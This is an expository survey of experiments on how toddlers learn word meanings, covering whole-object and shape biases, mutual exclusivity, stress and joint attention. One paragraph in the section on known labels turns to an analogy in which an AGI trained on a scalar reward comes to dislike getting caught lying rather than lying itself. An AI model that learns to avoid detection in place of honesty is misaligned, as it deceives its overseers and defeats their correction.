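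Toddlers learn nouns for things other than objects early. *Possible names* (Bloom, 1994) cites an analysis by Katherine Nelson and colleagues of the speech of 45 children aged 20 months. Nouns were the children's largest class of words, but only about half of those nouns named everyday kinds of object. Others named places ("beach"), times ("day") and events ("party"). Nelson had already questioned in 1988 whether constraints were the right explanation for how children learn words, and complained that some supporters of constraints were vague about whether children are born with them.

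Markman replied that the biases are defaults that other evidence can override. This fits the experiments well. Children do learn "wood", but when they hear a new word for an unfamiliar wooden object, they first guess that it names the object. Bloom objects that this reply is too easy. Children often learn people's names before they know any general word for people, such as "man", so mutual exclusivity cannot explain why they don't take "Fred" to mean "man". A defender can say that children treat people as special and override the taxonomic bias for them. But without a theory of when children override a default, a defender could explain away any word a child learned.

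Bloom's objection is fair if the biases are meant to explain how children learn words in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that children who hear a new word for an unfamiliar object first guess that the word refers to the whole object. Forced-choice tests could have refuted that claim.

Bloom also offers an alternative that covers more words. Bloom would rather derive the biases from general properties of language and thought than add special rules for word learning, and proposes that children connect grammatical categories with broad categories of meaning:

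- Noun phrases, including names and pronouns, refer to individuals.
- Count nouns, which can follow "a" or a number, refer to kinds of individuals. An individual can be a dog, but also a forest, a nap or a nightmare.
- Mass nouns, such as "water", refer to kinds of stuff that does not come in units.

Some experiments support the idea that children use grammar to work out what a word refers to. Katz, Baker and Macnamara (1974) introduced a doll to toddlers either as "a wug" or simply as "Wug". Even some 17-month-olds took "a wug" as a word for a kind of doll and "Wug" as the name of that doll. Bloom played three- and four-year-olds a rapid string of bell sounds, which they could hear as many separate sounds or one continuous noise. The experimenter called the sounds "feps" to some children and "fep" to others. Given a bell and a stick, children asked to "make a fep" tended to make one sound,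 while those asked to "make fep" made many. The whole-object bias cannot explain this result, because a sound is not an object.

But grammar does not explain the whole-object bias itself. Soja (1992) tested two-year-olds who had begun to use count nouns and mass nouns differently. When they heard a pile of stuff called by a count noun, many took the word to mean something like "puddle" or "pile". When they heard a solid object called by a mass noun, however, most still took the word to name the object rather than its material. Bloom accepts that links between grammar and meaning are not enough on their own. These links also cannot help a child who has not yet learned any grammar.

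### Built in or learned

In *Do Constraints on Word Meanings Reflect Prelinguistic Cognitive Architecture?*, Carey (1997) says that a theory of word learning has to describe the constraints children use and explain where they come from. One proposal is that these constraints come from how infants see the world before they know any words.

The best-known evidence is the experiment by Soja and colleagues on objects and substances. In one trial, the experimenter called a T-shaped metal pipe fitting "my blicket", then asked two-year-olds to choose between a plastic fitting of the same shape and pieces of metal. In another, the experimenter named a pile of hair gel, then offered a choice between a similar pile of hand cream and hair gel arranged differently. A child who always chose by shape would pick the plastic fitting and the hand cream.

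The fittings had more interesting shapes than the piles, which might have explained why children attended to shape only for objects. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore used simple objects, such as pyramids, and arranged the substances in elaborate patterns. The results hardly changed. With two options in each trial, the 24 two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number 89% of the time for objects but only 32% for substances. For 24 children aged about two and a half, the figures were 91% and 16%.

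Grammar did not seem to explain how the children distinguished objects from substances. Whether the experimenter gave a grammatical clue ("a blicket", "some stad") or not ("my blicket", "my stad") made no difference. The researchers also recorded the children's own speech and scored how well they handled count nouns. Among the two-year-olds, this score was unrelated to how sharply they made the distinction, and those with almost no command of the grammar did as well as the others.

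Soja and colleagues connect this result with earlier research on infants. Before they can speak, infants expect a solid object to hold together, keep its boundaries, and move as a whole along a continuous path. MIT OpenCourseWare calls things that behave this way "Spelke objects", after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. It suggests that children may take words to name whole objects because they already see the world as made of them. If so, the whole-object bias would need no special rule about words. A pile of sand would not trigger it because sand does not hold together when moved.

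Soja and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. Infants might distinguish objects from substances without using the distinction to interpret words, or without thinking of an object as one countable thing of a certain kind. Also, the children in the experiment were about two, so they had already had plenty of time to learn from hearing nouns, even if they had not mastered the grammar.

Researchers can also look for learning by comparing languages. Japanese does not mark the difference between count nouns, mass nouns and proper names. "This is a dax", "This is some dax" and "This is Dax" all translate as *Kore wa dax desu*, so a Japanese child cannot tell from the grammar which is meant. *Constraint on word-learning constraints* (Imai, 1999) describes a study by Imai and Dedre Gentner that adapted the Soja experiment for English and Japanese speakers. They tested children aged two,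 two and a half and four, and adults. The English instructions also avoided grammatical clues ("Look at this dax!"). Participants then chose between something of the same shape and something made of the same material. The table shows how the children extended the word.

| What the experimenter named | English-speaking children | Japanese-speaking children |
|---|---|---|
| A complex object, such as a lemon juicer | By shape | By shape |
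| A simple solid, such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax | By shape | No clear preference |
| A substance in a distinctive shape, such as hand cream | No clear preference | By material |

In both languages, even two-year-olds treated complex objects differently from substances. This is further evidence against Quine's conjecture that children acquire the distinction from grammar, since Japanese grammar doesn't mark it. But language seems to matter when a thing could be either an object or a lump of stuff. Imai concludes that children everywhere distinguish objects from substances, and that their language influences how they classify doubtful cases.

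However, the influence might be on how children interpret the word rather than how they see the wax. In one of the experiments by Soja and colleagues, English-speaking two-year-olds used count nouns about six times as often as mass nouns. An English speaker who hears "this dax" might therefore guess that "dax" is a count noun and look for an object it could name. In the meta-analysis by Abdelrahim and Frank, the shape bias was somewhat weaker outside the Indo-European languages, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than 80% of the results came from English speakers, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference.

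Landau, Smith and Jones suggested that children learn the shape bias from nouns. Many of the first nouns English-speaking children learn, such as "ball" and "cup", each name solid things that are similar in shape. A child who notices this could expect the next noun to name things of similar shape too, as in the overhypothesis model of Kemp and colleagues.

Linda Smith and colleagues (2002) tested this idea by giving toddlers the relevant experience early. Over seven weeks, 17-month-olds played with unfamiliar objects while an adult repeatedly named the objects. There were four categories with two objects in each, and objects in the same category had the same shape but differed in other ways, such as colour and material. Afterwards, the children extended names by shape, even for new objects with new names, while children without the training did not. Parents reported that the trained children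 also learned more object names during and after the study. Nobody had taught them those names in the laboratory, so the shape bias may have helped them learn.

This is the strongest evidence that experience can produce a shape bias, because the researchers controlled the experience. It does not show that children normally acquire the bias this way, or that they need no inborn help. The toddlers already saw the training objects as separate things with shapes they could compare, and the experimenters made it unusually clear what each name referred to.

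Bloom objects more generally that if children have to learn some words correctly before they can acquire a bias, something else must explain how they learned those words. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that the shape bias solves Quine's problem from the start, but much less of one for Smith and colleagues, who need only explain why learning speeds up. Children add words slowly for several months after their first birthday, and many then have a burst of vocabulary growth between about 17 and 24 months. They could learn the early words by some slower method, perhaps helped by how they perceive objects, and then use what they've learned about those words to learn later ones faster.

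The whole-object bias is more likely to be inborn, since it appears at 12 months and matches how infants perceive objects before they speak. The shape bias is more likely to be learned, because training can make it appear early. It is harder to tell whether the taxonomic bias is inborn or learned, as most of the evidence comes from preschoolers and familiar objects.

Forced-choice results from two-year-olds cannot settle these questions on their own. A child who picks the plastic pipe fitting might have been born expecting words to name objects. Or she might have noticed that each noun she knows tends to refer to things of similar shape, or believe that things of the same shape are usually of the same kind. Any of these could produce the same 89%, and testing more two-year-olds in the same way would only make that figure more precise.

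## Experiments on mutual exclusivity

Mutual exclusivity depends on which words a child already knows, unlike the biases towards whole objects, kinds and shapes. In the standard test, an experimenter puts out one object the child can name and one the child cannot, then asks for something by an invented name. Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds pairs such as a cup and some tongs, and said "Show me a dax". About 80% of the time, the children chose the object they could not name.

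Markman and Wachtel proposed that children tend to match a new word to an unfamiliar object rather than a familiar one because they assume each object has only one label. Some researchers accept that children make this choice but reject the explanation, so it is clearer to call the choice the disambiguation effect and the explanation the one-label rule.

### When the effect appears

Halberda (2003), in *The development of a word-learning strategy*, measured where infants looked, because looking is easier for them than pointing or handing things over. Thirty-seven infants aged 14 to 17 months saw a car on one screen and a phototube, an unfamiliar electronic part, on another. After three seconds of silence, a voice told them to look at the "dax". Halberda compared where each infant looked over the next four seconds with where that infant had looked during the silence.

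The 17-month-olds looked more at the phototube after hearing the word. The 16-month-olds showed no reliable change, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the car. All three groups looked at the right object when they heard "car", "cup" or "ball", so even the youngest infants could follow the task.

The reversal at 14 months is odd, because an infant with no strategy should look at random. Halberda showed the same displays to eleven more infants of that age, but the voice said only "Look at that". They did not turn to the car, so the new word had drawn the first group there. Halberda suggests that 14-month-olds look at the car to check whether it could be the dax, then run out of time or get stuck before they rule it out. It may also be that any name, known or not, draws infants to a thing they can name. If so, they should also look at the car when asked for a "ball" with only the car and the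 phototube on show, a prediction that Halberda left for later work.

The age at which infants first succeed is less certain than these results suggest, since each of the three groups had only 10 to 16 infants. *Fast mapping, slow learning* (Bion, Borovsky and Fernald, 2013) found that 18-month-olds looked at the new object 52% of the time, no better than chance. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Halberda counted any increase over an infant's earlier preference as success, whereas Bion and colleagues required infants to look at the new object more than half the time. An infant who starts out preferring the car can look at the phototube more than before and still fail Bion and colleagues' test.

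Most infants can already say some words before they show mutual exclusivity. Bion and colleagues cite a study by Mervis and Bertrand in which infants who did not show it could say 45 words on average, and those who did could say 95. In a study by Graham and colleagues, the averages were 82 and 237. Halberda concludes that children learn their first words without this strategy.

### How large the effect is

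*The role of developmental change and linguistic experience* (Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 146 results from 48 papers. The database entry *Mutual exclusivity* lists 2,505 participants. The pooled effect size was 1.27 overall and 1.37 for typically developing children in the standard task. Both are very large for experimental psychology, and about twice the 0.60 that Abdelrahim and Frank found for the shape bias.

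The average combines effects that increase steeply with age. The line that Lewis and colleagues fitted to the standard task implies an effect of about 0.3 at 18 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. Older children might do better simply because they are surer that a cup is called "cup". To check this, the researchers looked separately at experiments with two unfamiliar objects, in which the experimenter first taught the child a name for one and then asked for something by a second new name. The older children had not known the first name any longer than the younger ones, but the effect still grew with age. Something besides confidence in the familiar word must therefore be developing.

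Children's vocabularies grow as they get older, and too few published studies had measured vocabulary to separate its effect from that of age. Lewis and colleagues therefore tested 154 two- and three-year-olds on a tablet in a museum and also gave them a short vocabulary test. When one of the two objects was familiar, the children chose the unfamiliar one 84% of the time. Those with larger vocabularies did better, and once the researchers took vocabulary into account, age made no reliable difference.

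A child with a large vocabulary may also be more attentive or quicker in general, so this correlation does not show that knowing words strengthens the effect. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how much experience children had with the familiar object's name, and more experience produced a stronger effect. The effect is also weaker in children who are learning several languages, which again suggests that experience with language matters.

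### Choosing an object and remembering its name

A child who responds to a new word by handing over the tongs, an object they have no name for, has matched the word to the object but may not have learned it. Carey and Bartlett introduced the term "fast mapping" in 1978 for what preschoolers learned about a new colour word after an adult asked them a few times to bring "the chromium one" of two trays, "not the red one". After several months of weekly exposure, most of the children still did not fully understand the word. Later researchers often took a child's quick choice of object as evidence that the child had learned the word.

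Horst and Samuelson (2008) found that two-year-olds picked the right object for a new name but could not reliably find it again by that name five minutes later, so a correct first choice may be poor evidence that a child has learned the word. Bion and colleagues tested both the first choice and later memory at three ages. Children saw a new object beside a familiar one and heard a new word. Later they saw two new objects together and heard one of the new words again. The table gives the share of time they spent looking at the right object, with 50% as chance.

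| Age | Familiar word | New word, beside a familiar object | Same new word later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 66% | 52% | 49% |
| 24 months | 76% | 65% | 51% |
| 30 months | 82% | 68% | 59% |

At 24 months the children could work out which object the speaker meant, but as a group they showed no memory of its name. At 30 months their memory was only just better than chance. Another group of 18-month-olds remembered the names (59%) after seeing each new object on its own while hearing its name, so the test was not too hard for younger children. Children seem to have remembered a name less well when they had to work out its referent than when they were shown it.

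The two steps are still related. Children who looked more at the new object when they first heard its name remembered the name better, even after the researchers took age and vocabulary into account. But some children who showed no disambiguation effect already used hundreds of words, so the effect cannot be essential to early vocabulary growth.

Other experimenters have found that children remember such words for as long as a week. *Pragmatics aid referent disambiguation and word learning in young children and adults* (Bleijlevens, Contier and Behne, 2023) suggests that the number of words taught explains much of the conflict between studies. Studies that found good memory typically taught one word, so a child could pass by choosing the only object that anyone had drawn attention to. Some studies that did not find it presented as many as eight new words, which may have been too many for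 a two-year-old.

### Why children choose the unfamiliar object

Three explanations have dominated the debate:

- **The one-label rule.** The cup is already called "cup", and a thing has only one name, so "dax" must mean the tongs.
- **Pragmatic inference**, which is reasoning about what a speaker intends. Had she meant the cup she would have said "cup". She said "dax", so she must mean the tongs.
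- **A preference for novelty.** New words go with new things, and the tongs are the newer thing.

The first two work by elimination. The child starts with two candidates, rejects one and is left with the other, which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism (A or B; not A; therefore B). The two differ only in why the child rejects the cup. A child who goes by novelty doesn't need to consider the cup at all.

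All three predict the same choice in the standard task, so researchers have had to change the task to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Both objects nameless, one of them newer | Facts about the objects instead of names |
|---|---|---|
| One-label rule | Child chooses at random | Child chooses at random |
| Pragmatic inference | Child chooses the newer one if the speaker saw the other earlier and did not name it | Child avoids the object whose fact the speaker already knows |
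| Novelty | Child chooses the newer one | Child chooses at random if the objects are equally new |

The evidence that children match a new word to an object because the object is new to them is mixed. In an experiment by Horst and colleagues, two-year-olds who heard a new word picked an object they had never seen over nameless objects they had seen earlier. But children like to handle new things, and might have picked the same object whatever the experimenter said. Mather and Plunkett allowed for this by measuring how infants' looking changed once they heard the word. Infants shifted towards the newest object when a familiar one was also present, but showed no overall shift when the only choice was between a new object and one they had seen before.

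Bleijlevens and Behne (2024), in *Young Children and Adults Use Reasoning by Exclusion*, tested 75 two- and three-year-olds and 112 adults online. A cartoon bear asked for a "modi" or a "toma". Some participants chose between a familiar object, such as a car, and an unfamiliar one. The others chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which they had already watched drift across the screen for a total of 32 seconds. Children and adults chose the unfamiliar object well above chance when the other object was familiar. Both groups chose at random when the objects differed only in whether participants had seen them before.

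The researchers also looked for signs of elimination in the children's eye movements. Halberda had found earlier that three- and four-year-olds who were already looking at the right object when they heard a new word often glanced at the familiar one and then back. Someone who matches new words to new things has no reason to double-check like this. Bleijlevens and Behne found that, from about two years and five months, children double-checked more often for new words than for familiar ones, but only when one of the objects was familiar. Adults who had chosen between a familiar and an unfamiliar object mostly explained their choice by giving reasons against the familiar one.

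It is unclear whether this is logical deduction. Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022) point out that reasoning by exclusion has two components, "or" and "not", and a child might represent both without combining them to deduce a word's meaning. She might think only that if "modi" probably doesn't mean the car, it is more likely to mean the other object. Bleijlevens and Behne acknowledge that double checks are consistent with both deduction and this weaker inference. Double checks also don't explain how Halberda's 17-month-olds succeeded. Bleijlevens and Behne suggest that children too young to double-check may simply avoid the object they can name.

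These results are evidence that novelty is not the whole explanation, but they don't distinguish the one-label rule from pragmatic inference, because the car had a name and the bear could have named it. The earlier experiment by Bleijlevens and colleagues used two nameless objects, one of which the children had seen before. In one condition, the speaker had been there too and had not named it, which suggested that she meant the newer object when she now used a new word. In the other, she had been away. Two- and three-year-olds reliably chose the newer object, and reliably remembered the word five minutes later, only if the speaker had been present.

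Children can even reject a new object as the referent of a new word by inferring what the speaker means. Grassmann, Stracke and Tomasello (2009), in *Two-year-olds exclude novel objects as potential referents of novel words*, found that two-year-olds did this when the conversation gave them reason to think that the speaker meant something else. So pragmatic inference can guide children's choice of referent without a rule that each object has only one label, but this does not show that children rely on such inference when they know the name of one of the objects.

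### Facts instead of names

If the disambiguation effect comes from reasoning about speakers, it should not need names. Diesendruck and Markson (2001), in *Children's Avoidance of Lexical Overlap*, tested this with three-year-olds and pairs of unfamiliar objects. For some children, the experimenter called one object a "zev", then asked for "the jop". For others, she said of one object "my sister gave this to me", then asked for "the one my dog likes to play with". Both facts could be true of the same object, and a rule about labels would not favour the other one. Children still chose the other object on 73% of trials with facts, compared with 82% with names.

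Children might still follow a general rule that each object goes with one piece of information, so Diesendruck and Markson changed what the speaker knew. A puppet called Percy stayed inside his house, unable to hear, while the experimenter named one of the objects. He then came out and asked for something by a different name. Children still chose the unnamed object 78% of the time. This would count against the pragmatic account if the children thought Percy didn't know the first name. But when the experimenter asked the 16 children whether Percy knew the names, ten said yes and only three said no. They may have assumed that any English speaker would know a word like "zev".

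Diesendruck and Markson repeated the procedure with facts that people would not expect a stranger to know, such as who gave the experimenter a present. Children chose the other object 65% of the time if Percy had heard the first fact and 50% if he had not. A rule of one fact per object cannot explain this difference. The effect was modest, however, with 16 children in each condition, and the conditions did not reliably differ on the first trial. Diesendruck and Markson also accept that children might use a special rule for names and reason about the speaker only for facts.

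Later experiments give that possibility some support. In *Two-year-olds differentially disambiguate novel words and facts*, Scofield and Behrend (2007) tested children aged two to four on all four combinations of words and facts. The pragmatic account predicts the effect in all four, but they found it in only two. Two-year-olds chose the expected object more often than chance when both items were words, and less often than chance when both were facts. In *Is it a name or a fact?*, Malone, Kalashnikova and Davis tested 41 adults on the same four combinations. The adults also succeeded with two labels and failed with two facts.

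Poor social reasoning is unlikely to explain the adults' failure. A better defence of the pragmatic account is that listeners can infer more from names than from facts. People normally ask for a cup by saying "cup", so a different word suggests that they want something else. No particular fact is the normal way to ask for an object, so a speaker who mentions the dog may still mean the sister's present. This would explain why the effect is weaker with facts, but not why two-year-olds fell below chance.

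Children learn "animal" and "bunny" as well as "rabbit", which is a problem for the one-label rule. *By any other name* (2001) reports that 40 three- and four-year-olds learned new words for objects they could already name, and then used more than two words per object. The number of words preschoolers used for an object was unrelated to how strongly they matched new words to unfamiliar things. So at these ages, the disambiguation effect does not depend on a general refusal to give one thing two names.

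### Stress on the new word

*Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?* (Brody, Feiman and Aravind, 2024) proposes that children have no mutual exclusivity bias, and that speakers signal when two words contrast. They do this through what linguists call focus, which English speakers can mark by stressing a word. In "Carlos gave Lewis a Ferrari", stressing "Ferrari" implies a contrast with other cars, while stressing "Lewis" implies a contrast with other people.

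MIT's *Your child, the sophisticated language learner* (2024) describes three experiments with 106 two-year-olds. In one, a cartoon fox pointed to one of two objects and called it "the blicket", then told the child to point to "the toy". Either object could be a toy. Children pointed to the other object in 24% of responses when the fox said "toy" without stress, and in 89% when it stressed the word. The other two experiments replaced "toy" with invented words. Children took an unstressed new word 71% of the time to mean the object that the fox had already named, and a stressed one 87% of the time to mean the other object.

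Two-year-olds readily accepted a second name for the same thing when it was unstressed, which a one-label rule cannot easily explain. The proposal also explains how children learn both "rabbit" and "bunny", since adults who mean the same animal will normally leave the second word unstressed. *A Comment on "Why Do Children Think Words Are Mutually Exclusive?"* (Baguley, Cahoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that re-analysing the data in several ways gave the same results. This makes a statistical error unlikely, but nobody has yet reported the same findings with new children.

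It is less clear how far focus explains the older evidence. A speaker who says "Show me the dax" probably stresses the last word, so children in many earlier experiments may have heard a contrast that the experimenters did not intend. But the fox had just named one of the objects, which gave the stressed word something to contrast with, whereas in Markman and Wachtel's task the child had to think of "cup" unprompted. Brody and colleagues also have to explain why the 14-month-olds looked at the car and why the effect grows with vocabulary. Children may need time to learn both what stress means and the words it contrasts. The researchers suggest re-examining the earlier studies, recording how parents use focus, and testing languages that mark it by word order.

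### Known labels and a speaker's choice

A child has to know what a cup is called to exclude it. Toddlers often face several things they can't name, and the one-label rule can't help them choose among those. Pragmatic inference can sometimes work without a name, as when the speaker has already seen one object and ignored it, but it also depends on something the speaker could have said and didn't. The one-label rule doesn't involve the speaker explicitly, but it works only because speakers usually use different words for different things. If an adult used "dax" for the cup and the tongs equally often, a child who chose the tongs would be wrong half the time.

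A scalar reward, meaning one number at a time, offers no such contrast. In the earlier lying example, a detected lie brings −1 whether the designers meant to penalize lying or getting caught, so the AGI cannot reason that they would have sent a different signal if they had meant getting caught. The size of the number could indicate how bad the act was, but not which feature of it was bad. A child who knows "cup" and hears "dax" has a reason to look for another referent, but an AGI that has come to dislike getting caught has no such reason when it receives another −1, because the number is the same even when the designers have something new in mind.

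## Experiments on joint attention and the speaker's intention

When mutual exclusivity doesn't determine what a word refers to, a child can still watch the speaker. It is hard to tell in ordinary life whether children do this, because adult and child are often attending to the same thing. A child would link "dog" to the dog whether she worked out what the adult meant or just linked each word to whatever she was looking at. Experimenters have therefore set up situations in which the two strategies lead to different objects.

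### When child and speaker look at different toys

In *Infants' contribution to the achievement of joint reference*, Baldwin (1991) taught 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months new names for new toys. The adult looked at and named either the toy the infant was already looking at or a different one. If infants link a word to whatever they are looking at, they should attach the name to the wrong toy in the second case. The infants learned the names when the adult followed their gaze, and when she did not, they showed no tendency to attach the name to the toy they had been looking at.

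Baldwin (1993), in *Infants' ability to consult the speaker for clues to word reference*, tested 48 infants of three ages for two abilities, avoiding the wrong toy and finding the right one. An infant can do the first without the second. Afterwards, half of the infants answered questions such as "Where's the peri?" The other half answered "Where's the one you like?", to control for the possibility that infants choose a toy because they prefer it rather than because they know its name.

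| Age | Adult named the toy the infant was looking at | Adult named a different toy |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 months | No stable learning | No stable learning |
| 16–17 months | Learned the name | Did not find the right toy |
| 18–19 months | Learned the name | Learned the name |

The groups were small, with roughly eight infants for each age and type of question, so the exact ages are uncertain, but the order makes sense. At 16 or 17 months, infants seem to notice that the adult is looking elsewhere and avoid linking her word to the wrong toy. A couple of months later, they can use her gaze to find the toy she means.

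### Searching for a toy, and seeing a new one

Speakers don't always look at what they are talking about. Someone searching for her keys, for example, looks at many other things. Tomasello and Barton (1994), in *Learning Words in Nonostensive Contexts*, tested 24-month-olds using a similar search. An adult used a new word to say what she was going to find, rejected one or more toys, and was clearly pleased when she found the one she wanted. The children learned the word as a name for that toy, even though they had seen the rejected toys sooner after hearing the word and had seen the adult look at those toys too. In a companion study, children learned a new verb for an action that the adult did on purpose, but not for one she did by accident.

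Tomasello and Barton point out that the best-known constraints on word learning could not have helped the children work out which toy the word referred to. All the toys were whole objects without known names, so the whole-object bias and mutual exclusivity applied equally to each.

The adult's pleasure might simply have drawn the children's attention to the last toy. An experiment by Akhtar and Tomasello (1996) removed that clue. In a finding game, children learned that one particular toy was always in a toy barn. The adult then said "Let's find the toma" and went to the barn, but it was locked. The children never saw the toy after hearing its name, but they learned the name as well as children who watched the adult find the toy at once.

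Akhtar, Carpenter and Tomasello (1996), in *The role of discourse novelty in early word learning*, tested whether children can allow for what a speaker has and hasn't seen. A 24-month-old and two adults played with three nameless toys. The toys then went into a clear box with a fourth, which nobody had played with. The adults showed excitement about the contents and used a new word. Children took the word to name the fourth toy more often than in a control condition.

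That result could mean that children attach new words to things that are new to them. So in the second study, the child also played with the fourth toy while the adults were out of the room. When the adults came back and exclaimed over the box, all four toys were familiar to the child, and the fourth was new only to the adults. Children again learned the word as the name of the fourth toy. The researchers concluded that two-year-olds expect people to talk about what is new, and judge what is new from the speaker's point of view.

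This expectation may not be specific to words. In a study by Tomasello and Haberl (2003), an adult looked towards three toys and said "Wow! Cool! Can you give it to me?" without naming anything. Infants of 12 and 18 months assumed that she wanted the one she had not seen before.

### Could attention and memory explain it?

Michael Tomasello and Paul Bloom take results like these to show that children learn a word by working out what the speaker intends to refer to. On their view, children rely mainly on a general ability to understand other people, which they also use when nobody is speaking. Their critics accept that adults' behaviour guides children but think the process might be much simpler. A child might look where an adult looks, perhaps by reflex, and then link the word she hears to the object she sees, without needing any idea of what the adult had in mind.

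*Memory and attention make smart word learning* (Samuelson and Smith, 1998) applied this argument to the toys in the box. When the adults left the room, the child's situation changed, and people tend to notice and remember things they encounter in an unusual setting. Samuelson and Smith repeated the procedure with 48 children aged 18 to 28 months, but made the fourth toy distinctive by changing the setting in a way unrelated to what the adults had seen. The results were similar, so a child can pass this test without keeping track of what anyone knows.

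But children may have thought that an adult who deliberately changes the setting for one toy has some special interest in it. In *Two-year-olds' sensitivity to speakers' intent* (2004), Diesendruck, Markson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with 72 two-year-olds. Children linked the word to the distinctive toy when an adult had changed the setting on purpose, but not when the change was an accident or when the speaker knew nothing about what had happened before. Neither difference should have mattered if it were enough for the toy to stand out. This is strong evidence that two-year-olds care about the speaker's reasons, at least in this task.

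The attentional account does better with younger children. Samuelson, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Grounding Word Learning in Space*, re-examined another of Baldwin's experiments. In the original, a child saw one new toy on the left of a table and another on the right, several times each. The experimenter hid each toy in its own bucket, looked into one bucket and said "Modi!" She then took out the toy from the other bucket first. Children who linked the word to the next toy they saw would have chosen that one, but children chose the toy from the bucket the experimenter had looked into about two-thirds of the time.

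Samuelson and colleagues suspected that children were using location. On this account, the word directs a child's attention to the left, she remembers which toy she has seen there, and she links the word to that toy. They tested this with children aged 17 to 19 months. In their version of the experiment, the experimenter tapped a bucket and looked at the child while saying the word. Children choosing at random would be correct 50% of the time.

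| Where the toys had appeared | What the experimenter did while saying the word | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Each always on its own side | Tapped a bucket on one side | 73% |
| Switching sides | Tapped a bucket on one side | 48% |
| Each always on its own side | Pointed at an empty part of the table | 72% |
| Each always on its own side | Snapped her fingers to one side | 67% |
| Both in the centre, each on a tray of its own colour | Pointed at one of the trays, empty | 47% |

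Children did not learn the word when the toys had switched sides, although the experimenter's intention was as clear as when the toys had not switched. When the toys had kept to their sides, a snap of the experimenter's fingers was enough for them to learn it. Colour did not work in place of location, even though the children could match toys to trays in 70% of later memory checks. A computer model of spatial attention and memory reproduced the first four results and correctly predicted that colour would fail.

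Children can fail to learn a word even when it seems clear which object is being named. When the experimenter pointed at a toy in plain view and named it, children later picked it 79% of the time. If they had previously seen that toy only on the other side of the table, they picked it 41% of the time, no better than chance.

These experiments, which had between 12 and 16 children in each condition, show that success in the bucket task is poor evidence of mind reading, because children can succeed by relying on location. They do not show that toddlers ignore intentions. A child could understand that the experimenter means the toy in the left-hand bucket, yet lose track of which toy that is after seeing both on the left. The same doubt applies to the locked barn, where the toy always had the same distinctive hiding place. It is harder to explain by location why a deliberate change helps children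 but an accidental one doesn't.

Nurmsoo and Bloom (2008), in *Preschoolers' Perspective Taking in Word Learning*, asked whether children follow a speaker's gaze even when it is misleading. A screen stood between the child and the speaker, with two compartments open on the child's side. Only one had a window through which the speaker could see the toy inside. The speaker had handled both toys, but an assistant put them in place while she was away or had her back turned. She looked at the toy in the window and said either "There's the spoodle!" or "Where's the spoodle?" Her gaze was the same both times, but someone who asks where a thing is does not usually mean the thing in front of her.

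Children with an average age of just over four chose the visible toy on 77% of "There's" trials and the hidden one on 71% of "Where's" trials. The younger group, with an average age of two years and seven months, scored 69% and 50%. Their score on "Where's" trials was at chance, but if they had simply followed gaze, they would have chosen the visible toy as often as they did on "There's" trials.

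The older children might have assumed that "where" questions are about hidden things, so in a second experiment both toys were out of the speaker's sight when she asked. She had put one behind the screen herself, and the assistant had added the other while she was away, so she could only be asking about the second. Children of both ages chose it more than 80% of the time. When the assistant had hidden both toys, leaving no right answer, many children handed over both, and the rest showed no reliable preference.

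### From eye-catching objects to social clues

The two sides might be describing different ages. *Breaking the Language Barrier* (Hollich, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2000) reports 12 experiments with children aged 12 to 25 months and proposes the emergentist coalition model, in which children can use several kinds of clue from the start but weight them differently as they grow. At first they rely most on salience, or how eye-catching an object is. As they learn that gaze and pointing are better guides to a word's meaning, they rely on those more. According to *Baby Wordsmith* (Golinkoff and Hirsh-Pasek, 2006), ten-month-olds ignore the speaker, 12-month-olds notice her gaze but don't use it to learn words, and children of 18 to 24 months learn the name of whatever she is talking about, however dull it is.

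The claim about ten-month-olds comes from an experiment by Pruden and colleagues (2006). Infants saw an interesting object and a boring one while a speaker named one of them. They attached the word to the interesting object even when the speaker was looking at the boring one. In Scientific American's *Babies Can Learn Words as Early as 10 Months*, Pruden explains that infants of this age "simply 'glue' a label onto the most interesting object they see". A control study checked that the infants had not merely linked the word to a place. If this is right, joint attention matters at this age because infants learn the correct word when an adult names what already interests them, and may otherwise learn a wrong one.

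The middle of the timetable also has some support. In *The use of social and salience cues in early word learning*, Houston-Price, Plunkett and Duffy found that 15-month-olds could learn a word for an image when a recorded face turned to look at it. But when the face looked at a still image while another image moved, the infants did not learn what either word referred to.

Yurovsky and Frank (2014), in *Beyond Naïve Cue Combination*, accept that children use both the speaker's gaze and the salience of objects, but doubt that development consists of shifting weight from one to the other. They tracked the eyes of visitors to a children's museum, aged one to four, during short videos in which a woman turned towards one of two toys and named it three times. Older children did better when the toys were equally attractive, where age should make little difference if children only had to learn that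 gaze is more reliable than salience. Children of every age spent more than half of the time looking at the woman's face, and their ability to look away from it to the toy changed most with age.

In a second experiment, with children up to two and a half, one toy was much more attractive than the other. This made no reliable difference to where children looked while the woman was talking, and at every age they looked more at the toy she had turned to. In the later test, however, children tended to look at the attractive toy whatever word they heard. This is a problem for studies that measure learning by where infants look, because an infant who has learned the name of the dull toy may still keep looking at the attractive one. Yurovsky and Frank tested no children under a year old, so their results do not directly contradict Pruden's.

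Part of the disagreement may be verbal. Wildt, Rohlfing and Scharlau (2019), in *The Role of Saliency in Learning First Words*, argue that researchers reach different conclusions about salience because they define it differently. There is also evidence that infants begin to understand common words at around six to nine months, which is younger than the children in any of these experiments. Meylan and Bergelson (2021), in *Learning through processing*, propose that infants do so by linking sounds to things, before they understand other people's intentions. On this account, social insight helps explain why comprehension later improves so much. But whether the earliest words are mere associations is still an open question, according to Frank's encyclopedia entry on word learning (2024).

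### Natural pedagogy

Knowing which object a speaker means solves the problem of mapping but not that of extension. The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely address both with a proposal they call natural pedagogy. They think humans evolved to teach and to be taught. In their account, an adult gives an infant an ostensive cue, a sign that she is about to communicate something, when she makes eye contact, says the infant's name or talks in the sing-song voice people use with babies. The infant then expects her to refer to an object, and expects what she shows about it to hold for other objects of the same kind. If infants do expect this, they have a reason to treat "dog" as a word for dogs in general before they know anything about how nouns work.

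Senju and Csibra (2008) reported that six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an object only if she had first made eye contact or used baby talk. But as Kachel, Hardecker and Bohn (2021) note, Gredebäck and colleagues (2018) found that infants also follow gaze without such cues. The cues may still help, but they don't seem to be necessary.

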